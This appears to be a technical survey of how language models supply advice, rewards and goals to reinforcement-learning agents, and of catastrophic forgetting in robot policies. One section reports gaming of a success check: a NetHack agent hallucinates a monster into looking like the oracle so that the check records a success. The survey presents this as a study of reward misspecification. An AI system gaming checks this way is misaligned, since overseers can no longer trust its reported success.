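The language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, receives a description of the task and the documentation for RLang, a language for describing knowledge to reinforcement-learning agents. It writes small functions, such as one that checks whether a key is directly ahead, and a list of rules that use them. In the program for unlocking a door, the agent toggles a locked door or picks up a key if either is in front of it. Otherwise it heads for a visible key or, if it sees none, for a visible door, an order that encodes the knowledge that the key comes first. If it sees neither, it follows the wall.

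Kadkol and Wong watch the program play and describe any failures to the language model, which then rewrites the program. The simplest task needed no corrections and the longest needed about six, so the demonstrations require a little human effort.

Their first method turns the program into a head start for a deep Q-network (DQN):

1. The program plays the game, and the replay buffer keeps only the episodes that earned a reward. Unlike the recordings that LaMA-DT generates, these come from real play.
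2. The DQN trains on the buffer before it plays at all. It learns from the usual one-step target and from a second target that looks ten steps ahead: y₁₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁹r₉ + γ¹⁰ max Q(o₁₀, a′). The second target carries a reward at the end of an episode back ten steps at once.
3. The agent starts to play. It acts at random with probability ε/2, follows the program with probability ε/2, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value.

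ε falls from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first fifth of training, so the program chooses a quarter of the actions at the start and one in 40 once ε reaches 0.05.

Kadkol and Wong tested this on four tasks in MiniGrid, the grid world on which BabyAI is built. On the three tasks with keys and doors, an ordinary DQN earned almost no reward for most of its training, while the agent with the head start learned early. The fourth task, walking across an empty room, was easy enough for both.

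### Why a copied mistake has to be unlearned

Keeping only successful episodes doesn't remove the mistakes inside them. Suppose the agent holds the red key and faces the red door, with one empty square in between. It could open the door in two actions by moving forward and toggling. Instead, the program turns right, follows the wall around the room and opens the door on the twentieth action. The episode succeeds, so it goes into the buffer.

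With γ = 0.99 and a simplified reward of 1, training on the buffer gives turning right a value of 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. The true value of going forward is 0.99, but no recording contains that action, so suppose its estimated value is still 0. The agent turns right whenever it picks the action with the highest estimated value, and the program also advises turning right. The agent therefore goes forward only when it acts at random. At first it does so on about 4% of visits, because it acts at random a quarter of the time and chooses among six actions. With a learning rate of 0.5, successive tries raise the estimated value of going forward to 0.50, 0.74 and 0.87. It overtakes turning right on the third try, after about 70 visits on average. Once ε has fallen to 0.05, the same correction would take about 700 visits.

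Kadkol and Wong's second method, the value warm start, avoids this by transferring an opinion about situations and none about actions:

1. The program plays 200 episodes, and this time the method keeps all of them, including the failures.
2. A small network learns by behaviour cloning to imitate the program. In this version the program has access to the full state of the game, and the clone has to manage with the agent's partial view.
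3. The clone plays 200 new episodes. For each step, the method adds up the discounted rewards that followed, G.
4. A value network learns to predict that sum from the observation, by minimising (V(o) − G)².
5. The Q-network takes over the value network's layers, with one copy of its output for each action, so that Q(o, a) = V(o) for every action a.

At the red door, every action now starts with a value of 0.83. If the agent goes forward once, it reaches a square with a value of 1, and the update raises the value of going forward to 0.91. Turning right stays at 0.83, so one try is enough to rank going forward above it. The starting values indicate only that standing near the door with the key is promising, and the agent has to learn which action to take through practice.

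### What happened when the advice was bad

Some of the programs worked poorly on their own, mostly when their rules could use only the 7 by 7 squares in view. In UnlockPickup, where the agent must unlock a door, drop the key and fetch a box from the next room, one program alternated between a few actions without making progress, and another walked in a loop. Rules without memory are prone to such repetition because the same view always triggers the same action.

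To test how much such faults matter, Kadkol and Wong wrote three programs by hand, imitating the range of quality they had seen, and used each for the first kind of head start. The worst program reacted only to the square directly ahead and might try the door before fetching the key. In the empty room and on the simple unlocking task, all three led to similar returns within a million steps, so the quality of the advice mainly affected early learning. On UnlockPickup, however, the agent with the worst program levelled off at a return of about 0.1, while the other two started at 0.3 to 0.4 and kept improving. Bad advice seems to do little lasting harm when the agent can find the missing steps itself.

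A more controlled test of the value warm start began with a perfect program for UnlockPickup and replaced parts of it with random actions.

| Part replaced by random actions | Return of the program alone | Agent with value warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Toggling the door, or picking up the key | About 0.88 | About 0.9 within 0.5 million steps |
| Walking to the door | About 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
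| Walking to the box | About 0.2 | Similar only near the end of training |

A DQN without advice stayed near zero throughout. In the hardest case, which combined random walking to the door with random walking to the box, the agent levelled off at around 0.6. The first method did much worse with the same damaged programs. Its agents started well by copying, fell to nearly zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps, and mostly recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 by 2 million.

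These results support the value warm start well, but they don't show that it works only because it avoids copying actions. The warm start also uses failed episodes and complete returns, which the first method doesn't. Both methods keep using the program for exploration, and without a run that uses exploration advice alone, it's unclear how much the warm start contributes. Random actions are also a milder kind of error than walking in a loop, because an agent that moves at random near a door will eventually get through it.

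### One recommended action or a distribution

Advice can also act on the policy update. Zhou, Hu and colleagues, in *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, present LLM4Teach, which adds a term to the PPO loss:

L = L_PPO + λ · H(π_teacher ‖ π_agent)

H measures how far the agent's policy is from the teacher's, and λ shrinks during training. The teacher has to provide a probability for every action, which takes many queries if each action needs its own. Asking for a single recommended action instead would take fewer.

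Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, compared the two in CybORG, a simulated network of 13 computers that an agent defends against an intruder. The adviser was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained further on cybersecurity text. It was the best of four candidates but scored only 45.5 out of 100 on the team's test questions.

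When the agent chose an action, a mask lowered the probability of every action except the one the language model recommended. An extra loss term, −log π(recommended action), also trained the policy to make that action more likely. The mask and the loss term were phased out in steps of 25% and were gone after 64 episodes.

With single recommendations, the agent became far too certain. After 80 episodes of training only on the adviser's feedback, it gave its most likely action a probability of 99.96%, compared with 22% for an agent trained without the adviser for 100 episodes. A policy this certain hardly ever tries other actions, so PPO has few chances to discover a better one.

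Tholl and colleagues' alternative used probabilities that the language model had already computed while writing its answer. If the model assigns 0.6 to "restore", 0.4 to "analyse" and 0.7 to the operational server, then restoring that server gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Repeating this for every pair of action and computer produces a full distribution from one answer, and the loss then compares whole distributions. After the guidance ended, this agent averaged a reward of about 68, compared with 59 for the agent given single recommendations. It also started at a reward of about 55, compared with 25 for an unaided agent. The unaided agent caught up after roughly 4,800 episodes, so the advice improved early performance but not the final result.

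Making the advice usable took a lot of human help. The language model favoured computers with "enterprise" in their names over the more important operational server, even when instructed otherwise. After the researchers switched to neutral labels, it favoured whichever computers came first in the list. They eventually sorted the computers by importance and stated each one's distance from the server. A few hand-written rules using the same information might have given comparable advice, but the study did not include that comparison.

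### MIRA: storing, screening and fading advice

*MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) stores the language model's advice in a memory that the agent's own experience can correct. Before training, fewer than ten prompts to OpenAI's o4-mini produce a set of subgoals, such as picking up the key, and short sequences of observations and actions that should achieve them. Each sequence has an estimated reward and a confidence score. When the agent finds a better way to reach a subgoal, the method adds it to the memory. It also removes entries that have gone unused for long enough.

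If the memory offers no useful guidance for several episodes in a row, the agent queries the language model again. A screening step scores confidence in the new answer by the average probability of its tokens or, where that isn't available, by the agreement between several independent answers. It discards answers that score below a threshold, but a wrong answer with a high score can still pass.

For each step that the agent takes, MIRA looks up the matching entry in the memory and computes a utility:

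U = c × r × ρ × f

Here c is the entry's confidence, r its estimated reward, ρ the overlap between its goal and the agent's, and f the similarity of the positions and actions. A value near zero for any of them cancels the advice. PPO then uses an adjusted advantage:

A′ = ηA + ξU

Suppose the agent steps towards the red key early in training, when its value estimates are still poor and the advantage A is only 0.02. If c = 0.9, r = 0.5, ρ = 1 and f = 0.8, the utility is 0.36. With η = 0.8 and ξ = 0.3, the adjusted advantage is 0.124, about six times the original, and PPO reinforces the step much more strongly. During training η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0, so eventually only the real rewards drive the updates, though the agent may still keep behaviour it learned from the adviser.

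On a version of Frozen Lake, MIRA learned faster than plain PPO, but PPO eventually reached about the same return. The gains were larger and lasted longer on MiniGrid and BabyAI tasks. On tasks where the agent had to fetch a key for a door, or open two doors in the right order, MIRA succeeded about twice as often as a hierarchical agent that used skills supplied by a language model. These results are averages over four seeds.

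MIRA also needed little advice, using about 30 queries on a key-and-door task with distracting objects, while LLM4Teach used more than 500. LLM4Teach learned faster at first, but the two finished with similar returns. In *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same researchers compared their method with LLM4Teach on unfamiliar layouts of the simpler key-and-door task. LLM4Teach succeeded in 97.0% of episodes and their method in 95.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

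The choice of language model clearly affected the results. Gemma 3 27B recommended checking the door after every pickup, which wasted steps. Claude Sonnet 4 recommended cautious exploration, which slowed learning. The memory that o4-mini wrote led to the highest final return, partly because it included detours that proved useful.

### Hints that the agent can ignore

*Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025) lets the agent learn how much to rely on a language model's advice. Every five steps, the language model receives a map of the grid drawn in text characters and suggests an action. The suggestion is an extra input to an ordinary PPO agent, along with a flag that marks whether a hint is present. The agent is neither required to follow the suggestion nor rewarded for doing so.

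In a sample of 30 hints, 73% matched the best action. The table gives success rates in percent after training, with perfect hints from BabyAI's planning program for comparison.

| Task | No hints | Language-model hints | Perfect hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the only object | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Open a particular door | 74.2 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 17.2 | 29.5 | 42.1 |

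On the easiest task, the hints didn't change the final result, but the agent reached a 50% success rate after 120,000 steps instead of 1.08 million. Perfect hints helped a lot on the door task, but the language model's errors removed almost all of that benefit. The gain on the hardest task is fragile. It shrank to 1.7 points when hints came every ten steps, and the success rate was only 20.4% when the agent received both the hints and the written instruction.

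### When advice lowers performance

The clearest harm comes from consulting a weak adviser at every step. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026), Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters advised a BabyAI agent for 60 episodes. When the agent consulted the smaller model at every step, its average return was 0.056 on walking to an object, compared with 0.093 without advice, and 0.054 on a similar task with distracting objects, compared with 0.124. The larger model was hardly better. The agent was improving, but the adviser's poor choices kept overriding its own. These returns include the advised actions, so they don't show whether the agent's own network also learned less.

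Shihab and colleagues address this by querying the language model only when the answer is likely to help enough to justify the query. Their controller predicts the possible answers, estimates how much each would improve the return, subtracts a margin for error and compares the result with a penalty for querying. On the first task, it raised the return to 0.122 with 75 queries instead of about 3,400. On the second, it scored 0.116, slightly below the agent without advice, though the difference could be due to chance. Making the same number of queries early in each episode worked about as well. In a longer run on the first task, the advantage over no advice was no longer statistically significant after 500 episodes.

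Confidence is a poor guide to when to listen. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, trained BERT on the best actions for a small key-and-door puzzle until it was right 90% of the time. They then mixed its action probabilities with the agent's:

P = (1 − H) · P_adviser + H · P_agent

H is the adviser's uncertainty, from 0 to 1. In one case BERT's advice was to walk into a wall, with an uncertainty of only 0.23, which would give that advice a weight of 77%. Averaging several predictions, each with some of BERT's neurons switched off at random, made the uncertainty a little more reliable but improved the total reward over training by less than 2%. When Shihab and colleagues corrupted half of the advice, their safety check let through nearly half of the corrupted advice and rejected about a third of the correct advice.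 The agent received slightly more reward with the check turned off.

The usual protection against a flawed adviser is to fade out its influence during training, but this can hurt an agent that has learned to depend on the advice. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison also tried reducing BERT's weight steadily from 1 to 0. Total reward was 31% lower than with the uncertainty-based weight, and performance declined as the advice disappeared. The uncertainty-based version never withdraws the adviser completely, so its score measures the agent and BERT together. Both results come from a single random seed.

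Tholl and colleagues found the same dependence with a good teacher, an agent already trained on their network. They masked the actions the teacher did not recommend and gave the learner the recommendation as an extra input, but left out the loss term that trains the policy to agree with the teacher. The learner did well under the mask, then performed worse than an unaided agent when the guidance ended. An analysis of its decisions showed no sign that it had learned to use the recommendation. Its earlier performance had come from the mask, and its own policy had learned very little from the guidance.

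An adviser may also lack information the task requires. In one of MIRA's tests, the prompt described an agent that had searched everywhere and found no key, but didn't list what the agent was carrying. The sensible conclusion is that it already has the key. o4-mini gave a suitable answer when asked which action to discourage, but Gemini Pro did not. When Nourzad and Joe-Wong switched to Gemini Pro late in training and turned off the screening, the agent learned more slowly and its final return dropped slightly. By then the agent had learned enough from its own experience to avoid most of the harm from bad advice.

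## The language model as a source of rewards and goals

A language model can change what the agent is rewarded for, rather than act as an adviser that proposes or demonstrates actions. The agent then learns through practice which actions to take. To reward the agent for picking up the red key, the language model only has to identify holding the key as progress. It doesn't need to work out which way the agent should turn, or even have a list of the possible actions.

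### Goals suggested from the current scene

In ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), a language model proposes goals while the agent plays. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, designed it for a period of practice without any task reward. Each step works as follows:

1. A program describes the scene in words, including visible objects and the agent's inventory.
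2. The language model reads the description and suggests goals, such as "chop tree". The program removes goals that the agent has already achieved in this episode.
3. The agent acts, and a program writes a caption, c, of what it did.
4. A pretrained sentence encoder turns the caption and each goal g into vectors. The reward is the highest cosine similarity between the caption and any goal, or zero if that is below a threshold.

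Du and colleagues tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. The agent could choose from 260 actions, mostly verb-noun pairs, many of them nonsensical, such as "drink furnace". Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, suggested the goals. The agent learned to unlock about six of the game's achievements per episode, compared with fewer than three for agents rewarded only for novelty. An agent with hand-coded rewards for all sensible goals unlocked nine.

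About 65% of Codex's suggestions were sensible and achievable. Many of the others did no harm because the agent couldn't achieve them and so was never rewarded for them. Impossible goals made up 5% of the suggestions and none of the rewards, but goals that made little sense, such as attacking a plant, accounted for 32% of the rewards.

Some of the knowledge came from the prompt, whose examples included six of the ten good goals the agent was rewarded for. A prompt with only two example goals worked about as well, even though the share of good suggestions fell to 34%.

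Omissions may do more damage than bad suggestions. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone, so ELLM never rewarded the agent for that step. The later method in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) often restricts goals to a set of valid, executable instructions. This restriction removes useless goals but doesn't ensure that the model suggests every necessary one.

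Du and colleagues also tested ELLM in Housekeep, where a simulated robot has to put misplaced objects where people would keep them. The language model rejected at least 87% of the wrong places but accepted only 50% to 88% of the right ones, depending on the task. ELLM's agent did better than the novelty-seeking agents on three of four tasks, and did best on the two where the model accepted the highest share of right places.

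### Preferences between pairs of events

ELLM needs a language model throughout practice. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used one only beforehand, to compare events in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. NetHack shows a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Motif has three phases:

1. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, compares 500,000 pairs of screens by their messages, taken from another agent's games. It picks the message that suggests better play, or neither.
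2. A small network learns to assign each message a number, r, that reproduces these choices.
3. An agent trains with PPO, using that number as its reward, either alone or added to the game's own reward.

The second phase uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two numbers into the probability that the first message is the preferred one:

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If Llama ranks message 1 above message 2, the loss for that pair is −log P(1 ≻ 2). If it ranks them equally, the loss is −½[log P(1 ≻ 2) + log P(2 ≻ 1)], which is smallest when the two probabilities are equal.

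Suppose Llama prefers "The door opens." to "It's solid stone.", and the network initially gives both a value of 0. Then P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the values to 1.5 and −0.5, P rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If Llama had no preference, the same values would give a loss of 1.13, and training would move them closer together.

Motif then sets the lower half of the rewards to zero and divides the rest by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. The second time "The door opens." appears, its reward is therefore an eighth of what it was the first time.

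An agent trained only on Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The agent trained on the score rushed down the dungeon and met monsters it was too weak to fight, while Motif's agent survived longer and gained experience. On tasks that gave a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level, Motif's agent made significant progress, while agents without Motif never succeeded, even with a reward for novelty.

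The language model's judgements mattered, since a version that gave all messages the same value wasn't competitive. The model also has to know the domain. Larger Llama models led to better agents. When Klissarov and colleagues asked the largest Flan-T5 about NetHack, it described the game as a first-person shooter.

### Reward functions written as code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write the reward as a Python program:

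1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the environment's source code without its reward function, and writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A program trains an agent with each candidate and measures how well the agent does the task, using a separate fitness function that the task's designers supplied.
3. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, together with a record of how each component of its reward changed during training, and writes 16 revisions.
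4. The search runs for five rounds, and the whole process is repeated five times from the start. This makes 400 candidates for each task.

Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks (83%), with an average normalised improvement of 52%. On nine of the tasks, giving GPT-4 only the fitness scores, without the record of reward components, lowered the average result by 28.6%. Ma and colleagues also combined Eureka with training in stages to teach a simulated hand to spin a pen.

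Much of this success came from the search. The first round's rewards were worse than the experts', but those from later rounds were better. The search also selected candidates using the same fitness function that was used in the final comparison. Eureka therefore needs a reliable measure of success before it starts, and enough computing power to train hundreds of agents.

One version uses only one to four language-model calls per reward function. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for grid-world tasks and revise them after short practice runs. On a key-and-door task in an 8 by 8 grid, PPO agents succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without an added reward and 97.6% with a revised one. On a corridor task with a locked door, revision raised success from 31.2% to 86.7%, though results varied widely between runs.

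The first reward function could lower the agent's success rate. On LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, the success rate was 64.4% without an added reward, 38.2% with Haiku's first function and 54.4% after revision. Wang and colleagues found two common faults. Some functions gave so much reward for intermediate steps that the agent had little incentive to finish the task, and others used information from the environment incorrectly.

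It's less clear that revision itself produced the gains. Warning the model about common faults produced much of the same improvement. When first attempts and revisions both had the same warnings, revision showed no statistically significant benefit in any of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks, after correction for multiple tests.

### Language models as policies and as reward models

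A language model might be better at judging progress than at acting. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, using web tasks, Wordle, NetHack and Meta-World's robot arm. They compared GPT-4o, which chose actions directly without further training, with ordinary agents that learned from rewards. Those rewards came mostly from smaller models, Llama 3 for text and PaliGemma for images.

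One study compared four kinds of reward in four domains. Preferences between pairs of observations, as in Motif, were the only kind that worked in all four. Asking the model for a score from 0 to 5 did nearly as well on the web tasks but much worse on NetHack. Cosine similarity, the measure ELLM uses, did worst overall.

Rewards written as code depended on the model having extra information. On Meta-World, agents trained with GPT-4o's reward code succeeded in 0% of attempts when GPT-4o had only images, and in 79% when it also had an expert demonstration. Agents trained on PaliGemma's preferences succeeded in 72% of attempts without a demonstration.

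As a policy, GPT-4o matched the preference-trained agents only on the web tasks. It often failed to tell which of two observations would follow an action, and it predicted the next observation exactly 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. But the comparison favours the preference-trained agents, because they were trained in the environment and GPT-4o wasn't. Training in the environment had also turned Flan-T5 from a poor policy into a good one in BabyAI-Text. The results show that a language model can supply useful rewards where it can't yet act well, but they don't show that using it for rewards works better than training it as a policy.

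One example, similar to the red-door puzzle, used a grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. The learned reward was high when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door. An agent trained with this reward reached a high success rate in far fewer steps than one rewarded only at the goal.

The approach worked less well where the model interpreted the environment poorly. On a Meta-World task in which the arm sweeps an object into a hole, PaliGemma's preferences led to a success rate of only 15%. Klissarov and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on images of the task with captions written by GPT-4o. About 100 captioned images were enough for a significant improvement, with little loss on general tests of image understanding. The captions described the images and didn't rate progress, which suggests that PaliGemma's main problem had been identifying what the images showed. Training PaliGemma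 to output actions by behaviour cloning also improved success on the task, but it caused severe catastrophic forgetting.

In another test, the researchers changed the meaning of Wordle's colours. Llama's preferences then had little relation to good play until they added hints about the new rules to the prompt. Fine-tuning wasn't needed, perhaps because the new rules were easy to put into words.

### Rewards for something that resembles success

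*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied false positives, which are rewards for things the agent hasn't achieved, in vision-language models that compare an agent's on-screen behavior with a written instruction. The study tested Pixl2R, which bases its rewards on the current frame, and a variant of ELLM that bases them on recent changes and uses instructions written by experts. The main comparison was DEIR, an exploration method that rewards new observations. The study also proposed BiMI as a remedy for false positives. All the agents used PPO, and higher scores are better.

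| Added reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| ELLM variant | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM variant with BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

On average, the ELLM variant scored 41% lower than DEIR, and Pixl2R scored 49% lower. Both also did worse than PPO with no added reward, which is a case of negative transfer.

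Cosine similarity was part of the cause. "Take the red key" and "take the blue key" share most of their words, so their vectors can be close even though only one key opens the door. The similarity also stayed high when the researchers negated an instruction, reversed the order of its steps or cut off part of the agent's behaviour. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

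Huang and colleagues compared missed rewards with false ones by altering a reward model that was always right. One version withheld some of the correct rewards, and another added small one-off rewards at irrelevant places. The false rewards did more damage, plausibly because an agent that misses one reward can still follow the others, while a false reward draws it away from the task. But the comparison was uneven, because the first version removed rewards from a percentage of the rewarded states, while the second added them to the same percentage of the whole map, which probably meant many more errors.

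BiMI pays at most once per instruction, and only when the similarity q passes a high threshold:

reward = max(1 − f, 0) if q is above the threshold, and 0 otherwise

Here f is how often the model has recently marked the instruction as fulfilled, so an instruction that is marked fulfilled all the time earns little reward. Combining BiMI with DEIR worked clearly better than DEIR alone in Montezuma's Revenge, but only slightly better in MiniGrid and much worse in Crafter.

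ELLM's success in Crafter is compatible with these results because Du and colleagues used programs that wrote captions from the game's internal state. When Du and colleagues replaced the captions of the agent's actions with a trained model's captions, the reward missed 11% of achievements on average. It also often rewarded the wrong achievement when two descriptions shared a word such as "wood" or "collect". Performance fell but remained relatively good, so an agent can tolerate some false positives.

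*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) reports that when agents were trained only on a vision-language reward, their true reward rose along with it. There was a gap between the two rewards, but no sign within the training budget that the true reward fell while the model's reward kept rising. Longer training might have let the agents exploit the gap more.

Newer models still make such mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave a robot only 2 out of 5 for successfully pulling a drawer open. False negatives like this weaken the learning signal, and the same model also over-rewarded failures. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned to judge robot videos with yes-or-no answers rated too many attempts as successful. Counting an attempt as a success only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8 substantially reduced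 the false positives in a check of 40 hand-labelled attempts. Like BiMI, this approach misses some successes in return for fewer false positives.

### Rewards that lead away from the task

An agent can also collect rewards exactly as specified without doing what its designers wanted. One of Motif's NetHack tasks rewarded the agent for finding the oracle, a character more than five levels down. With Motif's reward added, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

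But the agent almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed near a monster without attacking until the hallucination made the monster look like the oracle. The environment checked only whether a nearby character looked like the oracle, so it recorded a success.

An agent trained on the task reward alone never found this trick. Klissarov and colleagues call the problem misalignment by composition, because two rewards that seem harmless separately can produce unwanted behaviour when combined. A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning produced an agent that descended the dungeon as intended. When the researchers stopped counting successes during hallucination, the agent still solved the task, but less often.

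General knowledge about a game can also be useless to a particular agent. Llama encouraged the agent to seek out armour and weapons, which is good advice for a human player, but in this version of NetHack the agent had no actions for using them. Without the division by N³, it got stuck in endless loops, pursuing objects that couldn't help it.

Even a fitness function may leave out something people care about. Ma and colleagues had a person describe how a simulated humanoid should improve its running, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The resulting agent had a safer, more stable gait. It ran a little more slowly than the one with the best fitness score, but a large majority of 20 people preferred it.

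### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Suppose the agent at the red door gets a bonus of 0.1 every time it picks up the key. With a discount factor of 0.99, alternately picking up and dropping the key for 100 steps earns about 3.2. Opening the door earns at most 1, so the bonus has made that the worse choice.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. It assigns each state a potential, Φ(s), which estimates how promising the state is, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

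F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is 0.5 with the key and 0 without it, picking up the key earns 0.495 and dropping it costs 0.5. One step later, that cost is worth 0.495 after discounting, so the two cancel exactly. Over an episode of T steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way:

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_(T−1) = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). It depends only on where the agent started, so the added reward can't make one policy better than another. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Müller and Kudenko (2026) explain in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that the guarantee for finite episodes requires every terminal state to have zero potential. The guarantee still holds if the potential changes during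 training.

Most language-model rewards don't have this form. ELLM and Motif reward events and never subtract the reward if the agent undoes its progress. Limiting repeated rewards prevents the key-dropping loop, but even a one-time bonus can make a detour worthwhile. Eureka lets GPT-4 write any reward function. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) therefore recommends that designers use potentials or explain why they need a more general reward. Converting an existing reward is not always safe, either. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a conversion method published in 2015 was later shown to be able to change the optimal policy.

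Potential-based shaping can't replace these rewards when an agent has no task reward, because it then gives every policy the same return and so provides no goal. ELLM's practice period and the version of Motif without the game's score both need a reward that works on its own.

Where a task reward exists, Müller and Kudenko turn preferences into a potential. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images, and a network learns from its choices with the same kind of loss as Motif's. The method maps the network's output to between 0 and 0.9 and sets the potential of terminal states to zero. Reaching the goal earns 1 and loses at most 0.9 in potential, so the step that reaches the goal always has a positive reward. Mistaken preferences can slow learning but can't change which policy is best, which makes it practical to use a small, less accurate model. In simulated robot tasks, the method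 reduced how much practice the agents needed.

The guarantee concerns the best possible policy, which an agent with limited training may never find. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit depends on the agent's initial Q-values and on the task's own rewards. The added reward can also be negative for a small step towards the goal. If a step towards the door raises the potential from 0.500 to 0.504, the added reward is 0.99 × 0.504 − 0.500, or about −0.001.

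The guarantee of potential-based shaping also does not fix a flawed task reward. The NetHack environment itself rewarded the agent for hallucinating the oracle, and potential-based shaping would not have changed that trick's return relative to the alternatives.

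## Keeping the pretrained knowledge while training on the domain

When researchers trained PaliGemma to output robot actions, it got better at the task but lost much of its general understanding of images. This loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new is called catastrophic forgetting, and it defeats the purpose of using a pretrained backbone. Researchers have measured it most recently in vision-language-action models.

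In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to put a green mug on a plate, then asked for a pink mug of the same shape. The arm picked up the green one in 90% of attempts. They also tracked a smaller model's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about the objects, colours and positions in images. The model lost 94% of that accuracy within 10,000 training steps of ordinary behaviour cloning.

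### How training changes the backbone

Many of these policies combine two networks. The backbone processes the camera images and the instruction, and a smaller action head turns the backbone's features, h, into movements. The head is new, so its weights start out random. Training compares the predicted movement with the demonstrated one and passes the error back through the head to the backbone's weights, θ:

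∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂h) · (∂h/∂θ)

The first factor depends on the head's weights, so early in training the backbone's features shift in whatever directions reduce the error of a nearly random head. A feature that separated pink from green may change as a result, and the action loss does not discourage this.

Narrow data can do similar damage without a new head. If every demonstration uses the green mug, a policy that ignores colour makes no mistakes in training. OpenVLA has no separate action head and writes actions with tokens that its language model rarely used. Yet *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that it scored zero on ten of twelve tests of image understanding. Its original backbone scored 54.6 on one of them, a set of questions about science diagrams. Several of these tests are multiple-choice, where guessing would score well above zero, so OpenVLA had probably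 stopped giving usable answers. The zeros may therefore overstate how much knowledge it lost.

The main remedies protect different things:

| Remedy | What it protects | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the backbone | All its weights and features | The features can't adapt to control |
| LoRA | The original weights, but not necessarily the adapted model's behaviour | Only low-rank changes are possible |
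| A penalty for moving away from the original | Weights, features or outputs, depending on the penalty | Tuning, and sometimes running a frozen copy |
| Continued training on text and images | Abilities that the extra data exercise | More data and computing, and a mixture to tune |
| Blocking the action head's gradient | The backbone, from the new head only | The backbone needs another training signal |
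| Merging weights afterwards | Abilities that training has already damaged | Both models, and data for fitting the mixture |

LaMo, the GPT-2 system for control without language, used the second and fourth together.

### Knowledge insulation

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, worked with π0, a policy from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It attaches an action head with 300 million parameters to PaliGemma, whose language model has about two billion. The head produces 50 steps of movement at a time by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into an action. In training, a program mixes the demonstrated action a with noise ω:

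a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω, with τ between 0 and 1

The head learns to predict ω − a from this mixture. When the policy runs, it repeatedly uses such predictions to remove the noise.

Freezing the backbone would be the easiest protection, but the robot then scored 0% on putting household items in a drawer. Driess and colleagues' explanation is that PaliGemma's pretraining included no robot data, so its features lack information that precise control requires. Their alternative, knowledge insulation, lets the backbone adapt but controls what it learns from:

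1. A program compresses each demonstrated movement into discrete tokens, and the backbone learns to predict them as it would predict words.
2. The action head learns the same movement as continuous numbers, using the backbone's features.
3. A stop-gradient operation prevents the head's errors from changing the backbone.
4. The backbone also trains on captions, questions about images and the locations of objects.

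The combined loss is:

L = −Σ log p(next token) + α‖ω − a − f(a_τ)‖²

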